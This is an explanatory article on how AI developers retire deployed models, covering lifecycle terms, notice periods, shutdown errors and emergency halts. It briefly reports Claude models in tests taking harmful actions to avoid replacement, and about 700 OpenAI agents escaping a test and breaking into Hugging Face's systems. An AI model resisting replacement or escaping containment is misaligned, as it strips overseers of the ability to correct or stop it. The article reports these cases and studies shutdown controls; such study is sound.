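# Model retirement and how fast a deployed AI model can be withdrawn

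## What it means to withdraw a deployed model

Model retirement is the practice of switching off older AI models, usually on a date the company announces weeks or months ahead. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A trained model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights and sell use of the model. A customer's software sends requests over the internet to computers that hold a copy, and those computers send back answers. Withdrawing a model means making those computers stop answering requests for it.

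Developers of hosted AI models can cut off existing users, which makers of ordinary software cannot do. A programmer can pin an old version of a software library and keep using it, but every request to a hosted model fails on its shutdown date, as Kim (2026) points out in *When the Model Retires*. Developers lose this power when a model's weights are public. Amazon Bedrock, which resells models from many developers, dropped Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on July 7, 2026, according to Amazon Web Services' *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Meta had published the weights, so anyone with a copy could keep using the model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to dangerous models after release, excludes open models because developers could hardly enforce restrictions on them.

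### Where a model runs

A popular model runs in several places at once. The best known is the developer's own app, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's claude.ai. The developer also sells access through an API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests. A bank's support chatbot, for example, may well depend on one. The developer runs both the app and the API and can switch a model off in either.

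The cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer other developers' models to customers who already rent computing from them, and the customer may not notice who runs the endpoint, the address to which requests go. Amazon sells Claude in two ways. On Bedrock, AWS operates the computers, sets the usage limits and processes the customer's data. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic does all three, and AWS handles only the login and the bill, as Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the Claude API, Claude Platform on AWS, the Claude service on Microsoft Foundry and one of two versions on Google Cloud as operated by Anthropic. It lists Bedrock and the other Google Cloud version as partner-operated platforms, where the partner sets its own retirement dates.

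The two Amazon services also draw on separate pools of computing capacity, and Anthropic suggests that customers run on more than one platform and switch between them when one fails. This is a sensible precaution against outages, but if a model were stopped on only one platform, software built this way would send its requests to another.

Products built on a model add another layer to its withdrawal. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, lets programmers choose among models from several developers, and GitHub names Amazon, Anthropic and Google Cloud as hosts of the Claude models it offers. GitHub could remove a model from Copilot, but if only Anthropic stopped serving it, the other two hosts would remain. Some large customers also pay for dedicated capacity, which is computing that a platform reserves for them. These reservations follow separate rules when a model retires.

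### What the lifecycle terms mean

Companies label each model with a lifecycle state, and Anthropic uses four. An active model has full support. A legacy model gets no more updates and may be deprecated next. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic has set a retirement date for it and recommends a replacement. A retired model is no longer available.

OpenAI uses three states: active, deprecated and shutdown. AWS's *Model lifecycle* also has three, and "legacy" means that AWS has set the model's end date. From that point, existing customers can keep using the model but new customers cannot start. At Microsoft, a model can pass through five stages, and it closes to new customers at the "deprecated" stage, not the "legacy" stage. Google Cloud blocks new access to a model one month before its retirement date.

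| Company | In ordinary service | Still answers, but on its way out | No longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Active, Legacy | Deprecated | Retired |
| OpenAI | Active | Deprecated | Shutdown |
| AWS | Active | Legacy | End-of-Life |
| Microsoft | Preview, Generally Available, Legacy | Deprecated | Retired |

The same term can have different meanings even within one company. When Microsoft's documentation lists a model as "Deprecated", its API gives the model's status as "Deprecating". In the API, "Deprecated" means that the model has already stopped working. Anyone checking from outside whether a model had been withdrawn would need to know this.

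Providers use different labels, but the sequence is the same everywhere. Deprecation is the announcement that a model will be retired on a later date. The notice period runs from that announcement to retirement, when a platform stops answering requests to the model. Retirement is specific to each platform. Claude Sonnet 4.5 retired on Anthropic's own platforms on November 30, 2026, but it stays on Bedrock until April 8, 2027. AWS says a model's state can also differ between Amazon regions.

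Which name a company withdraws also matters. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model, while an alias is an undated name that the developer can point at a different version. Anthropic specified that its retirement of Claude Opus 4.5 covered both the dated and undated names.

A retired model can remain available to some customers. In some cases OpenAI lets developers arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, and AWS makes an exception for customers who have a private arrangement with the model's developer. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it in claude.ai for all paying users and on the API by request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Microsoft grants no extensions.

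### Why developers retire models at all

Anthropic says it retires models to ensure capacity for new releases. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) states that the cost of serving models to the public is roughly proportional to the number of models in service. An old model that few people use therefore still takes up computing capacity that a new one could use. Microsoft says some deployment types for a new model become available only as older models retire and free their capacity. OpenAI says more generally that it retires older models as it launches safer and more capable ones.

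Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model has drawbacks. Users who value that model have to switch to another, researchers lose a subject of study, and in some of the company's tests, Claude models facing replacement took harmful actions to avoid it. Partly for these reasons, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists.

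None of these reasons for retiring a model involves danger. A company that retires a model to free up chips can announce it months ahead, and the published retirement dates come from decisions of this kind.

### The stages of a withdrawal

An emergency halt is a withdrawal without a notice period, which a company makes because it or a government thinks the model is dangerous or unlawful to serve. O'Brien and colleagues borrowed a four-part plan for such cases from cybersecurity: prepare, monitor, execute and recover. When several companies serve the same model, it helps to divide the middle of that plan into smaller steps. Someone notices a problem, someone decides what to do, the developer tells its partners, each operator cuts off requests, and someone deals with whatever is still running.

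A developer can be slow to notice a problem with its model. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that Hugging Face shut the attack down but could not tell who was behind it, and that four days passed before OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own. Those agents were still being tested and had no customers. When a model is already on sale, some dangers appear only after users combine it with new tools or find ways around its safeguards, and O'Brien and colleagues expect testing before release to miss some of them.

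Instead of shutting a model down, a developer can block particular users, limit how often anyone calls it, filter its output or forbid certain uses. Shutdown is the most drastic option, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that it can break customers' applications and in some industries lead to deaths. They want companies to decide in advance who may order a shutdown. Perez, a law professor, thinks the law has barely begun to address that question. The European Union's AI Act requires a "stop" button or something similar for high-risk systems, but Perez finds that such rules rarely specify who may use the control, when, or who is responsible if nobody acts in time.

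When a developer tells its partners that it is withdrawing a model, it depends on what they have already agreed to. Under Amazon's terms, for example, AWS sets the retirement dates for most models on Bedrock, but it follows OpenAI's timetable for GPT-6.1 Sol, including the exceptions for safety or compliance.

Cutting off requests is probably the easiest step. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates shutting down an AI system as relatively straightforward technically if the system is confined to data centres, and much more difficult once it has spread to personal computers. Commercial models of the kind companies retire run in data centres, but the data centres belong to several companies, and Perez stresses that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

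Dedicated capacity, private arrangements and the stored weights remain after the cut-off. O'Brien and colleagues count four measures as forms of shutdown: pulling a model from the market, cutting power to the machines that host it, destroying the model and its data, and forbidding its return until an independent review approves. A routine retirement involves only the first. Because the developer keeps the weights, it can bring the model back, which users who miss it would welcome. After an emergency, the developer would have to guard those weights.

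### Waiting time and working time

Cut-off time is the time between a decision or order to withdraw a model and the last request the model answers. In a routine retirement, it includes the notice period. Anthropic announced the end of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 30, 2026 and retired it on November 30, 61 days later. The company does not publish when it made the decision, but it must have decided before the announcement. The cut-off time was therefore at least 61 days. The schedule does not show how long it took to switch the model off, which may have been minutes or a day.

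A published retirement schedule shows how long a company chose to wait before withdrawing a model. The company needs at most that long, and may need far less. Collecting more schedules can't show how long the work itself takes, because the dates include the waiting. Measuring that requires a case in which a model was withdrawn without the wait.

OpenAI and Microsoft have both kept the right to withdraw a model faster than usual. OpenAI promises its minimum notice periods "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". Microsoft's terms allow an "emergency retirement", with shortened notice, for models that turn out to have security or compliance problems. These terms don't establish how quickly either company could withdraw a model, or whether it would be willing to if thousands of businesses used it.

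### Two readings of a long notice period

On one reading, companies have to wait before withdrawing a model because others depend on it. Customers have built products on the model, partners run some of its endpoints, and a sudden stop would do damage that nobody wants to be responsible for. O'Brien and colleagues feared in 2023 that companies would grow less willing to withdraw a model as more software came to rely on it. They noted that Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before many others depended on either. Users can also resist a withdrawal. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes how OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it after users objected.

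If the notice period is only a courtesy to customers, a company can drop it within the hour. The safety clauses support this reading, and so does Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, within hours of a US government order. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, about as long as Galactica, so customers had little time to come to depend on it. The reading also assumes that every operator does what the developer asks. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of controlling AI models in use and found the commercial building blocks for fifteen of them already in production, but judged those fifteen ready only where the company running the model cooperates.

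Kim searched public code on GitHub for changes that replaced a retired model and estimated that 82% of them came after the shutdown date. The estimate is consistent with customers depending on the models, since many were unprepared even with notice, but also with notice being a courtesy, since the developers switched the models off anyway.

The readings lead to different predictions about an emergency. If customers' dependence determines how fast a model is withdrawn, halts should come late or only in part, partners should lag behind developers, and important customers should win exceptions. If notice is a courtesy, a halt should reach every platform within hours and stay in place while customers complain. Each reading could be right about a different stage, since a company able to cut off requests in an hour may still take weeks to give the order. The hardest test would be a sudden halt,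 on both the developer's and its partners' platforms, of an old model that a great deal of software depends on.

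## How much notice developers give

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish what customers can expect when a model retires, along with dated records of past announcements. Together, the policies and records show how long each company chooses to wait before retiring a model that has nothing wrong with it, and how closely it follows its own rules.

### The written promises

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, which are fully released for customers to build on. Specialised variants, such as those for chat, coding or long research tasks, get at least three months. Preview models, offered for early trial, may get "much shorter notice, such as 2 weeks", and OpenAI advises businesses not to rely on them unless they can switch to another model quickly.

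OpenAI also changes its notice rules. In August 2026, its *Deprecations* page did not list image generators among the models that get three months' notice. By November it had added them, and on November 10 it announced that GPT Image 2 would shut down three months later. OpenAI had given previous image models six months. Anyone who built on GPT Image 2 in the summer expecting the general six-month minimum got three months instead.

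Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring any publicly released model. For each active model, it also publishes a tentative date before which it does not expect to retire the model. For Claude Fable 5, that date is June 9, 2027, a year after its release. A model can stay active after its date passes, as Claude Haiku 4.5 has since October 15, 2026. Anthropic can announce a retirement 60 days before the published date, so the notice period may end on that date.

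Google commits to less. It publishes "earliest" shutdown dates for its generally available Gemini models and promises at least two weeks' notice for previews, according to Kim. In a note on its deprecations page, which a commenter quoted in a Hacker News exchange with mijoharas, Google says it will give the exact date "with advance notice" but doesn't specify a minimum. A company that builds on Gemini therefore has a rough idea of how long the model will last, but not of how much warning it will get before shutdown.

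OpenAI emails customers who are using a model it plans to retire and puts the shutdown date in a field that their software can check. Anthropic emails only customers of its own Claude API. Customers who use Claude through a cloud platform have to look up the dates, even where Anthropic runs the service.

These promises cover the API, not the apps. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two smaller models would leave ChatGPT 15 days later, on February 13, and that nothing would change in the API for the time being. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, but API customers can use it until April 1, 2027, more than a year longer. OpenAI promised in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* to give them advance notice before GPT-5.1 left the API. ChatGPT users probably get less notice because they can pick another model from a menu, while a business has to test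 a replacement and often change its code.

### Anthropic keeps to its minimum

Anthropic has announced eleven sets of retirements since 2024. The notice in each case, counted from the dates Anthropic publishes, was as follows.

| Claude model | Announced | Retirement date | Notice in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 and Claude Instant | Sep 4, 2024 | Nov 6, 2024 | 63 |
| Claude 2, Claude 2.1 and Sonnet 3 | Jan 21, 2025 | Jul 21, 2025 | 181 |
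| Opus 3 | Jun 30, 2025 | Jan 5, 2026 | 189 |
| Sonnet 3.5 | Aug 13, 2025 | Oct 28, 2025 | 76 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Oct 28, 2025 | Feb 19, 2026 | 114 |
| Haiku 3.5 | Dec 19, 2025 | Feb 19, 2026 | 62 |
| Haiku 3 | Feb 19, 2026 | Apr 20, 2026 | 60 |
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Apr 14, 2026 | Jun 15, 2026 | 62 |
| Opus 4.1 | Jun 5, 2026 | Aug 5, 2026 | 61 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 30, 2026 | Nov 30, 2026 | 61 |
| Opus 4.5 | Nov 23, 2026 | Jan 22, 2027 | 60 |

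Anthropic has never given less than 60 days' notice before retiring a model. For most of 2025 it gave more, sometimes three times as much. Since December 2025 it has given 60 to 62 days every time, both for the small, old Haiku 3 and for recent flagships such as Opus 4.5. The notice would probably vary more if it reflected how hard each model was to switch off or how many businesses depended on it, so Anthropic appears to be using its minimum as the standard.

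Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that came before Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Six months later it had still not set a retirement date, although by its own definition a deprecated model has one.

### OpenAI's record and the 92-day notice

OpenAI used to give much less notice than it does under its present policy. On March 20, 2023, it announced that it would shut down its Codex models, which wrote computer code, three days later. At least one of them seems to have stayed available after that, because OpenAI also lists code-davinci-002 among the models it shut down in January 2024.

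Notice became longer and more regular after that. The table lists some models from OpenAI's two most recent schedules, with the minimum notice each would get under the policy in force in November 2026.

| OpenAI model | Announced | Shutdown date | Notice in days | Current minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 32K | Jun 6, 2024 | Jun 6, 2025 | 365 | Six months |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | Apr 14, 2025 | Jul 14, 2025 | 91 | About two weeks |
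| o1-mini | Apr 28, 2025 | Oct 27, 2025 | 182 | Six months |
| DALL·E 2 and 3 | Nov 14, 2025 | May 12, 2026 | 179 | Three months |
| GPT-4, o1, o4-mini and the first GPT-4o snapshot | Apr 22, 2026 | Oct 23, 2026 | 184 | Six months |
| GPT-5 and o3 | Jun 11, 2026 | Dec 11, 2026 | 183 | Six months |
| GPT-5.1 | Oct 1, 2026 | Apr 1, 2027 | 182 | Six months |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Oct 14, 2026 | Jan 14, 2027 | 92 | Six months |
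| GPT Image 2 | Nov 10, 2026 | Feb 10, 2027 | 92 | Three months |

Until October 2026, OpenAI met its six-month minimum notice for its main language models to within a day, and it often gave preview models far more than two weeks' notice. On October 14, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" version of each from its API on January 14, 2027, after three months' notice instead of six.

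OpenAI gives no reason on its schedule and is not known to have given one elsewhere. A developer complained on the OpenAI Developer Forum that the shutdown came "without required notice", and nobody had replied by mid-November.

These models do not seem to belong in the three-month group, because they are not previews, image generators, or chat, coding or research variants. In April 2026 OpenAI gave 184 days' notice for an earlier snapshot of GPT-4o and for GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in the GPT-4.1 family. The company was also still applying the six-month rule, since it gave GPT-5.1 six months' notice only 13 days before the GPT-4o announcement.

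The exception for safety or compliance would allow shorter notice, but OpenAI has not invoked it here. A safety problem is unlikely to be the reason, since OpenAI will keep selling the models for three months. A compliance deadline some months away would fit the dates better, but there is no evidence of one. OpenAI may have wanted the computing capacity back sooner and decided that its customers could manage with less notice.

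OpenAI gave short notice for tts-1, its text-to-speech model, as well as for GPT-4o. It announced on October 1 that it would shut tts-1 down on January 6, 2027, 97 days later. In August it had given six months' notice for whisper-1, which turns speech into text, so the shorter notice for tts-1 seems hard to explain by OpenAI counting speech models as specialised. According to a thread on the developer forum, customers had received an email about the tts-1 shutdown while the deprecations page did not mention it.

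OpenAI has also postponed shutdowns. The clearest record is a user's running list in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the same forum. An early version of the list gave January 16, 2026 as the shutdown date for codex-mini-latest, with a comment that the model was still working on January 20. The later version and OpenAI's own page both give February 12. OpenAI also stated in August that it had shut down an older speech snapshot, gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20, on July 23, but its November schedule has the snapshot running until January 6, 2027. Either the snapshot never closed or OpenAI brought it back. Forum users had argued that its successor did not follow instructions properly, which may have been a factor.

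### Google's moving dates

The best-documented postponement is the retirement of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap and widely used model. When Google released the model, it gave an earliest possible shutdown date one year away. It later set a firm date of March 31, 2026, then moved it to June 1. Customers learned of the change at different times, and one asked in *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date*, a thread on Google's developer forum, whether the new date was an extension or a mistake in the documentation.

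In *Extend EOL for Gemini Flash cost-effective models*, developers had asked for another six to twelve months of the 2.0 models, or a successor at a similar price, because they used the old models to read scanned documents and could not afford the replacements. Google gave them two more months and did not explain why in its changelog. It may have been waiting for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a new model in its low-cost line, which it released as a preview on March 3 and in full on May 7.

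The length of this notice is uncertain. Google's changelog gives the June 1 date in an entry for February 18, which would mean 103 days' notice. Kim dates the postponement to early March, which would mean about 90 days. Google could have edited the February entry afterwards.

The dates for Gemini 2.5 moved more often:

- Google first listed June 17, 2026 as the earliest date for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. A customer pointed out in a request for clarification on Google's developer forum that the newer models were still previews.
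- The date then became October 16, as a poster noticed in *Are Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash now paid models*.
- On August 3 Google removed the date and stated that it had not announced one, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of edits to Google's documentation.
- On September 18 Google limited the 2.5 models to people who had used them before. It wrote that they were "not deprecated" and would run "until further notice", and that the limit would protect capacity for existing and new work.
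- On November 2 it deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, and on December 1 it began sending requests for them to newer models. These last dates come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reposts Google's announcements.

Customers had months of vague warning and 29 days of firm notice. Those who read "until further notice" in September had ten and a half weeks of service left.

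In July 2026, between two of these changes, the 2.5 models stopped working three months before their published shutdown date. Posters in *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date* reported that every request failed with a message that the model was no longer available, and one described "a massive production outage". During the outage, a user reported that Google's separate cloud service was slow but still answering. Service then came back, and one poster suspected that Google had disabled the wrong model. Posters in *Gemini 2.5 flash suddenly return 404* reported that new accounts still got an error after that, because the model was closed to new users. Google announced that restriction in its changelog two months later.

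The two Google services can also give different retirement information for the same model. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer asked why Google Cloud listed October 20, 2026 as the model's retirement date when the Gemini API had no date. Google operates both services, so the difference cannot come from a partner's separate schedule.

Google has given widely varying amounts of firm notice for other models. In the table, notice runs from when Google announced a definite date to when it shut the model down or began sending its requests to another model.

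| Google model | Announced | Cut-off date | Notice in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-004 | Dec 3, 2025 | Jan 14, 2026 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Feb 26, 2026 | Mar 9, 2026 | 11 |
| Veo 2 and Veo 3 (video) | Jun 15, 2026 | Jun 30, 2026 | 15 |
| Imagen 4 (images) | Jun 15, 2026 | Aug 17, 2026 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.5 Flash | Oct 8, 2026 | Oct 8, 2026 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash | Nov 2, 2026 | Dec 1, 2026 | 29 |
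| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash (video) | Nov 5, 2026 | Dec 3, 2026 | 28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Dec 1, 2026 | Dec 15, 2026 | 14 |

Google gave 11 days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, less than the two weeks it promises for previews. It never set a minimum for released models, so the other notices broke no promise. On October 8, Google announced that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been out for eight weeks, and Google had advertised an introductory price for it that was to last until the end of December. Google called Gemini 4 Argon its most capable model on October 13 and is due to withdraw it nine weeks after that date.

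The October 8 change is the closest case in these records to a released model disappearing without warning. It shows that a developer can stop serving a current product on its own platform on the day it tells customers, though how long Google had been preparing is unknown. The change also caused customers little disruption, because most of their software would have kept working with a similar model as the replacement. In an emergency halt, a developer might have no safe model to send the requests to, and would then have to accept that its customers' products would fail.

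### What the safety exception allows

OpenAI reserves the right to skip its usual six-month notice period for safety or compliance reasons. It does not say what counts as a safety concern, who in the company makes the decision, or how short the notice can be.

In the August version of the policy, OpenAI also promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" if it had to retire a model early for these reasons. By November it had removed that promise. OpenAI had reorganised the whole page, so it may have been tidying up rather than changing its mind. Without the promise, the published policy would allow OpenAI to shut down a model with an hour's notice or none.

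There is no sign that OpenAI has used the exception for an API model. It gave no safety explanation for any of the retirements it listed between 2022 and August 2026, and the reasons it did give were usually declining use, reliability or a simpler choice of models. In November 2026 it gave 88 days' notice that it would retire GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview, a cybersecurity model, although two weeks would have been enough for a preview. Customers with dedicated capacity can sometimes keep a model after its shutdown date, and the exception doesn't specify whether they could keep one retired early for safety. If they could, the early retirement would achieve little.

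Anthropic had promised 60 days' notice before any retirement, and its deprecations page has no safety exception. It still cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under the government order of June 2026. Anthropic later restored both models and lists them as active, so it can regard the episode as an interruption rather than a retirement. Google sets no minimum notice period for released models, so it has little need for an exception.

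None of the three policies would delay an emergency halt on the developer's own platforms. This fits the view that notice is a courtesy, at least under the rules. It is weaker evidence of how companies would behave, because a company can reserve the right to skip notice and still hesitate to use it against its largest customers. The exceptions also do not bind partners that run their own copies of a model.

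Skipping the notice period has a drawback even when the decision is right, because notice gives people time to catch mistakes. In April 2026, OpenAI sent an email announcing what Kim calls its largest set of retirements so far. The email wrongly included the model text-embedding-3-small, and OpenAI corrected the error months before the planned retirement. When Google's Gemini 2.5 models failed in July, customers learned of the problem when their own products broke.

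## What happens on the shutdown date

Suppose a company runs its support chatbot on Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's own API. When someone types a question, the chatbot's software sends Anthropic a request containing the text, an account key and the name of the model. Until Anthropic retired the model on November 30, 2026, its servers checked the key, looked up the name and passed the text to machines that held the model's weights and produced an answer. Since then, the same request has failed with error 404, labeled "not_found_error", and the chatbot has no answer to show unless its programmers planned for this.

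A request to a retired model may return a 404, the code a web server also returns for a mistyped address, so the company that sent it may start by looking for a bug in its own software. OpenAI returns a 404 with a message that the model "has been deprecated", according to Portkey's *model_deprecation_error*. That wording is confusing, because OpenAI's documentation uses "deprecated" for a model that still works. Microsoft returns 410 Gone, the code for something that has probably been removed permanently. Amazon Bedrock gives the clearest message, that the model version "has reached the end of its life". In *JAWS UG AI/ML #32 Amazon BedrockモデルのライフサイクルとEOL対応/How Amazon Bedrock Model Lifecycle Works*, a talk to a Japanese group of Amazon Web Services users, the developer quiver (2025) showed this error after calling Claude 2.1.

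Google Cloud says requests for a retired model typically return a 404. In *Vertex AI generative models return 404 NOT_FOUND*, a user whose unchanged code had worked for about two months received a 404 saying the model "was not found or your project does not have access to it". Because the same message covers both situations, an outside tester cannot tell whether the model was retired or the project lacks access. A successful reply is also weak evidence that the model is still available, because a different model may have written it.

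### When the user sees no error

In a consumer app, the company controls both the model and the software that calls it, so it can replace the model without changing the interface. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT in early 2026, users' old conversations opened in a GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4 model. OpenAI also moved custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, to the closest successor. Business and university customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom GPTs until April 3, seven weeks longer than everyone else.

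ChatGPT's voice and image features did not change when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. OpenAI explained that these features run on separate models, which use a base model similar to GPT-4o. The similarity caused no difficulty in a routine retirement, but if OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o because of a flaw in its training, it would have needed to check whether the related models had the same flaw.

Google does something similar for developers on its Gemini API. On March 9, 2026, it shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview and redirected the name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and it did the same with the Flash models in October. Requests for the old model still succeed, but the newer model answers them, so the old one is as unavailable as if Google returned an error. Customers' products keep running, but on a model the customers may never have tested.

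Aliases change models in the same way, except that the customer has agreed to the change in advance. Software that used the alias "gemini-flash-latest" switched to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on January 21, 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, with no edit to its code. An alias does not always protect against a shutdown, though. On Google Cloud, "gemini-2.0-flash" pointed to a snapshot of Gemini 2.0 Flash, so customers who used the alias still had to change their code when Google retired that model.

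Retiring an alias can also leave the model behind it running. When OpenAI announced its large set of retirements in April 2026, a developer complained in *Deprecation notice* that the list included the alias "gpt-4-turbo" but not the dated snapshot it pointed to. Customers could only assume that the snapshot would be retired too. To halt a model in an emergency, a company would have to block every name that leads to it.

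### Microsoft's automatic upgrades

On Microsoft's Azure cloud, a customer sets up a deployment, an endpoint of its own that runs a chosen version of a model. Microsoft can later put a new model behind that endpoint, and the customer chooses whether to upgrade as soon as there is a new default version, only when the current version expires, or never. If the customer chooses never, the deployment stops working on the retirement date. Customers on preview models don't get this choice, and Microsoft either moves them to a newer model or ends the deployment.

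On March 31, 2026, Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o by automatically upgrading deployments to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had not been available for Standard deployments, which run in a single region, so Microsoft added it in the eight regions where customers would need it. In Azure Government, its separate cloud for US public bodies, Microsoft replaced one of the versions with GPT-4.1, and only where it offered GPT-4.1 in the same region and deployment type. It does not upgrade deployments that have no such match.

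Some customers lost GPT-4o before the scheduled retirement date of March 31, and others kept it much longer. Mamidgi (2026), in *Replacement Models for Retired Models supporting Assistant API*, posted a customer notice on Microsoft's support forum that promised upgrades "during the weeks prior to retirement". According to a reply to Patel (2026), in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, the March 31 retirement applied only to Standard deployments. Deployments that draw on capacity across several regions, or on reserved capacity, had until October 1, so the same versions of GPT-4o stayed available on Azure to customers who had bought them that way.

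Automatic upgrades also do not cover everything. A Microsoft moderator told Mamidgi that assistants built on GPT-4o, which keep their own instructions and conversation history, would not move to GPT-5.1 by default. Customers had to create a new deployment and point the assistant to it, or the assistant would return errors.

### Removal by region

Cloud companies run their services in separate groups of data centres called regions, and they often withdraw a model from one region at a time. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* described this as the company's normal practice in 2024. Microsoft (2024) said it would begin stopping requests to a set of older models on July 5 that year and finish within two weeks. An earlier automatic upgrade from one version of GPT-4 to the next ran from November 30 to December 3, 2023.

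Moving a single customer takes far less time. Microsoft says it can move a reserved deployment to a new model in 20 to 30 minutes without downtime. A whole retirement takes days or weeks, probably mostly as a precaution, since a company that goes region by region can catch a mistake before it affects everyone. In an emergency it could retire the model in all regions at once and accept more mistakes, but these figures are not enough to estimate how long that would take.

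Under Amazon's older policy, which covers models launched on Bedrock before September 7, 2026, a model becomes unavailable "on, or soon after" its end-of-life date. On October 29, 2025, quiver sent a greeting to Claude 3 Sonnet in Amazon's Northern Virginia region and got a reply, 100 days after the model's end-of-life date there, July 21. This is one person's test of one model in one region, but it shows that a model can still be running after its scheduled end date. Under Amazon's newer policy, which leaves out "soon after", AWS removes the model from all regions after the end date.

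Amazon sets different end dates for different regions. It ended Claude 3 Haiku on September 10, 2026 in eleven regions, but set the date at November 13 for five others and November 27 for Canada. Once a model enters its legacy period, Amazon may cut off existing customers before the end date if they have not used the model for 15 days.

### What happens to things built on the model

Many customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples so that it writes in a certain style or sorts documents by their own rules. The customised version depends on the original model and usually retires with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* calls customisation the clearest casualty of retirement.

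Customers who fine-tuned GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 will lose their customised models when OpenAI shuts those models down on January 14, 2027. They will not be able to train replacements through OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning service, which stops accepting new training jobs on January 6.

Google has also retired fine-tuned models along with the originals. In *Vertex*, a customer quoted an email in which Google said it would discontinue Gemini 1.0 Pro, "including all fine-tuned versions". The email did not name the customer's model, a fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it was unclear whether that model would remain available. A user in *Gemini-1.5-flash-001-tuning is not found for API version v1beta* could still see tuned models in their account, but every request to them returned a 404 error.

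Microsoft gives fine-tuned models more time. In its January 2026 notice, it promised that existing fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o would run for one more year after March 31. It has since extended that to October 1, 2027, and existing customers can keep training new versions until at least April 2027. OpenAI will close the original model on its own API months earlier.

Leaving fine-tuned copies running after the original model is shut down merely prolongs a routine retirement. In an emergency it could defeat the purpose of the shutdown, since a fine-tuned model keeps most of what the original learned and probably most of its dangers. Halting GPT-4o, for example, would achieve little if thousands of customised copies kept running.

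On Azure, customers who reserve capacity pay for an amount of computing that they can use with any of several models. When one model retires, they keep the computing but have to choose another model, because Microsoft does not upgrade these deployments automatically. On Bedrock, customers cannot reserve new capacity for a model once it enters its legacy period, but they can use what they have already reserved.

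Batch jobs are large sets of requests that a platform processes in the background, often overnight. Azure customers have to create a deployment of the new model, resubmit their jobs to it and then close the old deployment. Google Cloud blocks new access to a model in its last month, and the block also covers batch jobs and tuning.

Agents are more fragile because they send the model a new request at each step of a task. If the model retires mid-task, the agent would fail at its next step unless the platform redirects requests to a successor, which would then have to finish the work. Replacing an agent can also mean changing the software around it. On September 17, 2026, Google released a new version of Antigravity, an agent that writes and runs code, and scheduled the old one to shut down 18 days later. The new version used different names for its tools and edited files line by line instead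 of rewriting them. Customers who only read the agent's final answer had to change one name, but those who ran its tools on their own computers had to rewrite the code that handled those tools.

### What survives a retirement

On the shutdown date, the company cuts off customers' access to the model. It can reject requests that name the model, send them elsewhere or put a different model behind an endpoint. None of these steps requires it to delete anything, so it can usually restore access.

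A model can remain available to some customers after its shutdown date. OpenAI defines shutdown as the point when a model stops accepting requests "through the standard API", which leaves room for access through dedicated capacity arranged with its sales team. Amazon also allows private arrangements but does not say who has them, so an error from Bedrock does not show that the model is unavailable to everyone.

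Claude Opus 3 is the most open example of continued access after retirement. Paying users of claude.ai could still talk to it, and Anthropic said it would grant requests for API access "liberally". Anthropic chose this model because many users were fond of it and researchers found it interesting, and it has not promised to do the same for others. The arrangement suits a model that was not retired because of danger.

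Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but that would require the computing capacity it now frees by retiring them.

### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

Reopening a route also requires that the weights still exist. On November 4, 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of models it releases publicly and of those it puts to significant internal use from then on. It called this a small and cheap step that would avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the promise as going beyond anything seen at other AI labs, but thought much remained to be done to preserve access to old models as well as their weights.

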